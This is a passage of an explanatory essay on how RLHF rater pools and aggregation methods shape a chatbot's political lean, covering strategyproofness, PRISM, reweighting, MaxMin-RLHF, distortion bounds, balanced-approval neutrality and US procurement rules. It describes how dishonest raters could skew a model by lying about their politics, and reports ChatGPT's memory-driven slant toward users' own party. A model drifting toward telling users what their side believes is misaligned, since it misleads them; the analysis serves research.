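In the worst case, one strategic rater can reduce the total benefit from nearly the maximum to nearly zero, however many other raters there are. In the example used to prove this, all the others mildly prefer answer A, and one rater gets a tiny benefit from answer B. That rater claims to care about a feature of B that nobody actually cares about, as much as all the others together care about theirs, and B wins. This works only if the method lets one person claim so strong a preference and an answer has a suitable irrelevant feature. Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's labels, so a rater who supplies one label in a thousand is much less able to do this.

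Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any strategyproof method, meaning one under which no rater can gain by lying, delivers in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit, where k is the number of raters. With 100 raters, that is 1 percent. The proof relies on a voting theorem from the 1970s, which showed that with three or more possible winners, a voting rule that doesn't use chance can keep voters from gaining by lying only if it lets one voter decide everything. If the other 99 want something else, the rule satisfies one person instead of 99.

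They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, then takes the median instead of the average. If five raters value a feature at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median and the average are both 3. If the last rater claims 100, the average jumps to 22 but the median stays at 3. The most a rater could gain by lying shrinks as each rater gives more labels, and halving it takes about four times as many labels. The guarantee assumes that a model can adjust each feature of its answers independently, which real language models may not be able to do. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also limits the gain from lying without eliminating it, and under its method a group does best by naming its real favourite.

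Taking the median discards sincere strength of feeling along with exaggeration. In the college-advice example, leaving out the Pell Grant slightly helped most users but did more harm than good overall. A median rule would still leave it out. A political minority that cares strongly about a subject would lose in the same way.

Developers could also reward honesty. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, give raters more influence as their record improves, and prove that people who want influence then do best by telling the truth. But their raters judge matters that sensors can later check, such as whether a road is congested, and there is no such check for political questions such as whether the government should raise the minimum wage.

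For questions without a checkable answer, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older payment schemes such as Bayesian truth serum, in which people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Such payments could discourage careless or lazy rating, but they would do less to stop someone who took the job to change the model and is willing to give up the bonus.

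## What would make feedback representative

People who ask for representative feedback may want raters who resemble the public, a result in which every group's views count, or answers that every group accepts. A developer can achieve any one of these without the other two. For example, it could recruit raters who match the public exactly and still produce a one-sided chatbot, because tuning can amplify a narrow majority.

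### Recruiting a wider group

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) tested how much recruitment matters. In late 2023, 1,500 participants born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models about subjects of their own choosing and rated the answers on a slider. Elle and others later used these ratings to audit reward models. The participants included British and American samples matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. At £9 an hour for about 70 minutes each, their pay came to roughly £16,000 in total. A commercial dataset would need far more ratings, but recruiting a varied group is evidently affordable.

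The researchers then let panels drawn from the two national samples pick the model they liked best, and measured how well that choice suited everyone. Panels of ten picked a poor model more often than panels of 100. In the American sample, panels made up only of men tended to pick models that suited other people less well. Panels of 100 white Americans appeared to pick slightly better models for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but their choices left non-white people worse off.

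American participants chose even the most popular model only 45 percent of the time when it appeared beside up to three others. Picking at random would give about 25 percent. A better panel couldn't have removed this disagreement, because people preferred another model more than half the time.

PRISM's participants were all English-speaking online workers and were still disproportionately White, Western and educated. Kirk and colleagues also did not match the national samples by party, so a sample could have the right ages and ethnicities and still lean well to the left or right.

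Even if the pool of raters is balanced, the few who judge a particular question may not be. If half the pool is liberal and half is conservative, three raters picked at random will all come from the same camp a quarter of the time. With ten raters, seven or more will come from one camp about a third of the time. A company that recruits raters from a minority also has to retain them. Filters that penalise disagreement can remove dissenters, and AI personas are a poor replacement for them.

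### Answers that differ enough to choose between

Raters with different preferences can't express them if the answers they see are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model offers two secular replies, a religious rater can only pick the better one.

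The researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday prompts. Three of the answers came from a set written to span a range of values, such as traditional versus secular, or economic and physical security versus self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, whose English answers almost all fell on the secular, self-expressive side. That range of answers matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

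Developers usually generate the answers that raters compare by asking a model the same question several times. When Zhang and colleagues did this, an average of 15 percent of four-answer sets included a traditional answer. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share to 60 percent.

The researchers also tested whether the variety of answers affects what a model can learn. An AI judge picked which answer in each pair better reflected a chosen value, and the researchers tuned two Llama models on those labels. With ordinary answers, the tuned models beat the originals on that value only about half the time, no better than chance. With deliberately varied answers, they won roughly 70 to 90 percent of the time. Because the same AI judge chose the labels and scored the results, the experiment shows that the models could learn a preference from varied answers,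 but not that real people would like the outcome.

This remedy is cheap, and without it, money spent on recruiting more widely may be wasted. Zhang and colleagues used it to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the five countries, at $28 to $90 an hour.

### Weighting the raters a company already has

Pollsters who interview too few people from one group usually count that group's answers more heavily, and a developer can do the same with labels. Suppose a company has 1,000 raters, 800 liberal and 200 conservative, and wants each side to count equally. Each rater's weight is

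weight = target share / actual share

That gives a weight of 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625, for each liberal and 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5, for each conservative. In the minimum-wage example, where 80 percent of liberals and 30 percent of conservatives choose the case for a rise, weighting lowers that answer's overall share from 70 to 55 percent.

The price is precision, because half the result now depends on 200 people. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

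effective sample = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size is 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²), or 640. The weighted labels are about as precise as labels from 640 unweighted raters, and the margin of error grows from about 3.1 to 3.9 percentage points.

A more serious problem is that each conservative now has four times the influence of each liberal, and the company usually relies on raters to report their own politics. Suppose 50 of the liberals say they are conservative but otherwise rate honestly. The company sees 750 liberals and 250 conservatives, and adjusts the weights to 0.67 and 2. The weighted share favoring the minimum-wage increase rises from 55 to 60 percent, and with the usual assumptions the tuned model argues for it 98 percent of the time instead of 88. These raters' preference labels are all honest, so a search for suspicious labels would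 find nothing.

Asking raters about their politics months before the rating work, among many other questions, would make it harder for them to plan a lie about their politics. Capping the largest weight would limit the damage from such lies but would leave some of the original imbalance.

Coyne sees little reason to weight raters by group when they only apply the company's own judgement. Coyne sees more reason to do so when raters show what a community thinks or make decisions on its behalf.

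### Averages and the worst-off group

Weighting changes how much each group counts towards an average, but raising the average can still make the model worse for one group if it improves enough for another. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) propose tuning a model for whichever group it currently serves worst. The table compares the two rules for 80 liberals and 20 conservatives, with invented values between 0 and 1.

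| Answer | Value to liberals | Value to conservatives | Average | Value to the worst-off group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (for a rise) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B (against a rise) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C (both cases) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.6 |

Averaging selects A, and the worst-off rule selects C.

The method doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their labels. It then retrains each reward model on its raters' labels and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During tuning, it keeps checking which group's reward is lowest and improves the language model for that group.

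In the larger tests, GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67 percent of one group's labels and 70 percent of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, the model predicted 72 percent of the majority's labels but only 42 percent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging for each group, preferred a tuned model's answers to the starting model's, averaged over three pairs of groups.

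| Training | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reward model, ten to one | 55% | 45% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 55% | 53% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57% | 57% |

Protecting the minority did not make results worse for the majority here. But MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from equal numbers of each group, so the middle row is the fairer comparison, and most of the minority's gain came from using equal numbers. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so a four-point difference could easily be due to chance. In a smaller test with GPT-2, one group wanted cheerful film reviews and the other wanted short ones. A review can be both cheerful and short, whereas one answer can't fully satisfy people who want opposite conclusions about abortion.

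The rule also gives a small group something close to a veto. Suppose 1 percent of the public values answer C at 0.1 and a refusal to answer at 0.2, while everyone else values a refusal at 0.25. The rule would then choose the refusal, and the average value would drop from about 0.67 to 0.25. Since the method finds its groups from the labels, it might also treat coordinated hostile raters as a separate group, which the tuning would then protect.

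### What comparisons can't reveal

Both rules depend on knowing how much each answer is worth to people, which comparisons alone can't always reveal, as the college-advice example showed. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how costly this can be. They assume that each rater follows a personal version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (value of A − value of B)))

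The values run from 0 to 1. The number s measures how reliably raters choose what they prefer. Gölz and colleagues call it beta, but it is unrelated to the drift penalty.

Suppose s = 5 and 20 of 100 people value A at 1 and B at 0. The other 80 value B at 0.1 and A at 0. The 20 choose A about 99 percent of the time. The 80 care only a tenth as much, but they still choose B 62 percent of the time. The labels therefore split almost exactly 50 to 50, and anyone who saw only the labels would think the answers equally good, even though A's average value is 0.20 and B's is 0.08.

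Distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value a method delivers. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

This is about 1.1 when s is 1, 2.5 when s is 5 and 5 when s is 10. Oddly, more reliable raters make the problem worse. Raters make fewer mistakes when they care more, so their errors carry information about how strongly they feel, and more reliable raters make fewer errors to learn from.

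RLHF and DPO can do worse than this minimum. Without a limit on how far the model may drift from its starting point, they rank answers by Borda count, and their distortion can reach about twice the minimum when s is large. With such a limit, distortion can grow exponentially with s. In the example used to prove this, nearly everyone loves answer C, likes A a little and gets nothing from B, which a tiny minority loves. Raters mostly compare A or B with C. The majority nearly always picks C, so the minority's few votes are enough to give B a higher score than A. If the starting model almost never writes C, the drift limit leaves only A and B to choose between, and RLHF picks B even though nearly everyone prefers A.

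Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head votes. Gölz and colleagues proved that it achieves the minimum distortion, with or without the drift limit. These results describe worst cases for a single prompt with unlimited labels, so they don't predict how badly a real chatbot serves its users.

Developers could instead ask people how strongly they feel, as PRISM did with its slider. But Kirk and colleagues caution that such scores are noisier, harder to compare between people, and easy to exaggerate.

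### Answers that both sides approve of

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a standard for a chatbot's answers rather than for the choice of raters. Under this standard, a chatbot asked about a controversial topic should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side consider fair to their view, with the same percentage approving on both sides. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval" and compares it to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

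Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, first discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. From those that remain, they choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. The first step is needed because a refusal to answer might annoy everyone equally.

They tested this on 7,434 Americans and 20 disputed issues, using questions adapted from Reddit posts. They had to collect new data because Zhang and colleagues' dataset contains no political prompts, and PRISM doesn't record where people stand on issues. Participants gave their own position, read an answer without knowing which model wrote it, and rated how much they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response". Scores run from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement), with 0.5 as neutral.

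| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, told to present both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

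Grok's default answers were as even as the two-sided ones, but both camps liked them less. The two-sided answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60 percent of the issues. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both camps.

GPT-5.4 produced the two-sided answers when instructed to, without new labels or tuning. A company can therefore make its answers more acceptable without changing who rates them. The measure also depends less than an ordinary vote on who takes part, because it averages approval separately for each side. A survey with four liberals for every conservative would still weight the two sides equally.

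Each side's approval was lower for a balanced answer than for one that argued its own case, but by less than 0.10 on average. The drop was much larger on some issues, at 0.26 for conservatives on abortion and 0.14 for liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who object to seeing the other side's case at all. On school vouchers, one participant wrote that there "are not two sides of this coin".

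That participant's complaint is harder to dismiss when one side has the facts wrong. Stray and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than facts, such as whether the climate is changing. Real users mix the two, and an answer could win equal approval by leaving out a fact that one side dislikes. Stray and colleagues expect that requiring approval from both sides will encourage accuracy, but they didn't test this.

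### Standards in place of votes

The answers to some questions shouldn't depend on public opinion. If a user asks how a tariff has affected prices, an economist's judgement is worth more than that of 1,000 randomly chosen people. A company can also write rules for how its model should handle disputed questions and train raters to apply them, which reduces the influence of the raters' own politics. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to treat opposing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis", according to Fortune (2025). Outsiders can read such a standard and test a model against it, which they can't do with the unpublished opinions of anonymous contractors.

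But the company picks who writes the standard, and the public has no say in the choice. Expertise doesn't settle how to weigh a fetus against a pregnant woman's freedom, or jobs against wages. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, partly because people disagree about what it is, and that developers can only approximate it.

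Coyne suggests having qualified people judge whether an answer is accurate and a representative panel judge the parts that depend on values. The company would have to agree in advance to accept the panel's decisions, even when it disagreed with them. This seems the most sensible use of representative raters, though people can disagree along political lines about which parts of a political answer are factual.

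### The government as customer

The White House's *Executive Order 14319* (July 2025) allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these rules and failed to fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the system.

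In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to carry this out. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and set up a way for staff to report violations. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own guidance on applying the principles to purchases.

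The case for the order is that a government may reasonably refuse to pay for a partisan tool, and can do so without regulating what everyone else uses. The order can also make information public. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance bans no particular model and mainly requires vendors to explain how they build, train and modify theirs. Those explanations might reveal more about raters than companies have published so far, although the order doesn't mention raters. Because the neutrality rule covers only intentional judgements, a political lean caused by careless recruitment of raters might not break it.

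The main drawback is that whoever holds power gets to define neutrality. The order names one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", as an example of what to keep out, and a later president could name another. It also includes no test of whether a model is neutral. A vague rule with a financial penalty may encourage companies to avoid politics altogether. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall cites the Fairness Doctrine as a precedent. From 1949, it required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, and many people believe it led stations to avoid those issues.

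### A different answer for each user

A chatbot that adapts to its users doesn't have to find one answer for everybody. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which half of users want one answer and half want another. Any fixed mix of the two answers satisfies half of the users on average, while a model that recognises each user can satisfy them all.

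Their method extends Gölz and colleagues' guarantee to every group on a list fixed in advance, even when the groups overlap, as women and conservatives do. It needs only one comparison from each rater. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best single mix of coffees would have been 28 percent better than Nash learning's choice, but only 8 percent better than the new method's. Nobody is harmed if conservatives and liberals get different coffee, but with political information, users might each hear mostly what their own side believes.

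ChatGPT already does this to a small extent. Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, just before the November midterms, for *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026). A browser extension asked election questions through each person's own account, twice with memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated each answer's slant from −3 (favoring Democrats) to +3 (favoring Republicans) without knowing whether memory was on.

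With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or less than a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. ChatGPT explicitly recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. The results are preliminary, and AI judges can misread slant, but any constant bias in the judges would largely cancel out because they rated answers with memory on and off.

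Memory caused this shift without any change to the preference labels, so representative raters would not have prevented it. Memory also makes political bias harder to detect, because a researcher who tests a chatbot from a new account won't see the answers a long-standing user gets, and neither will other users. Stray and colleagues prefer one source that both sides trust to separate sources for opposing camps. Their approval scores suggest that many people would accept such a source, even though they like an answer from their own side a little more.
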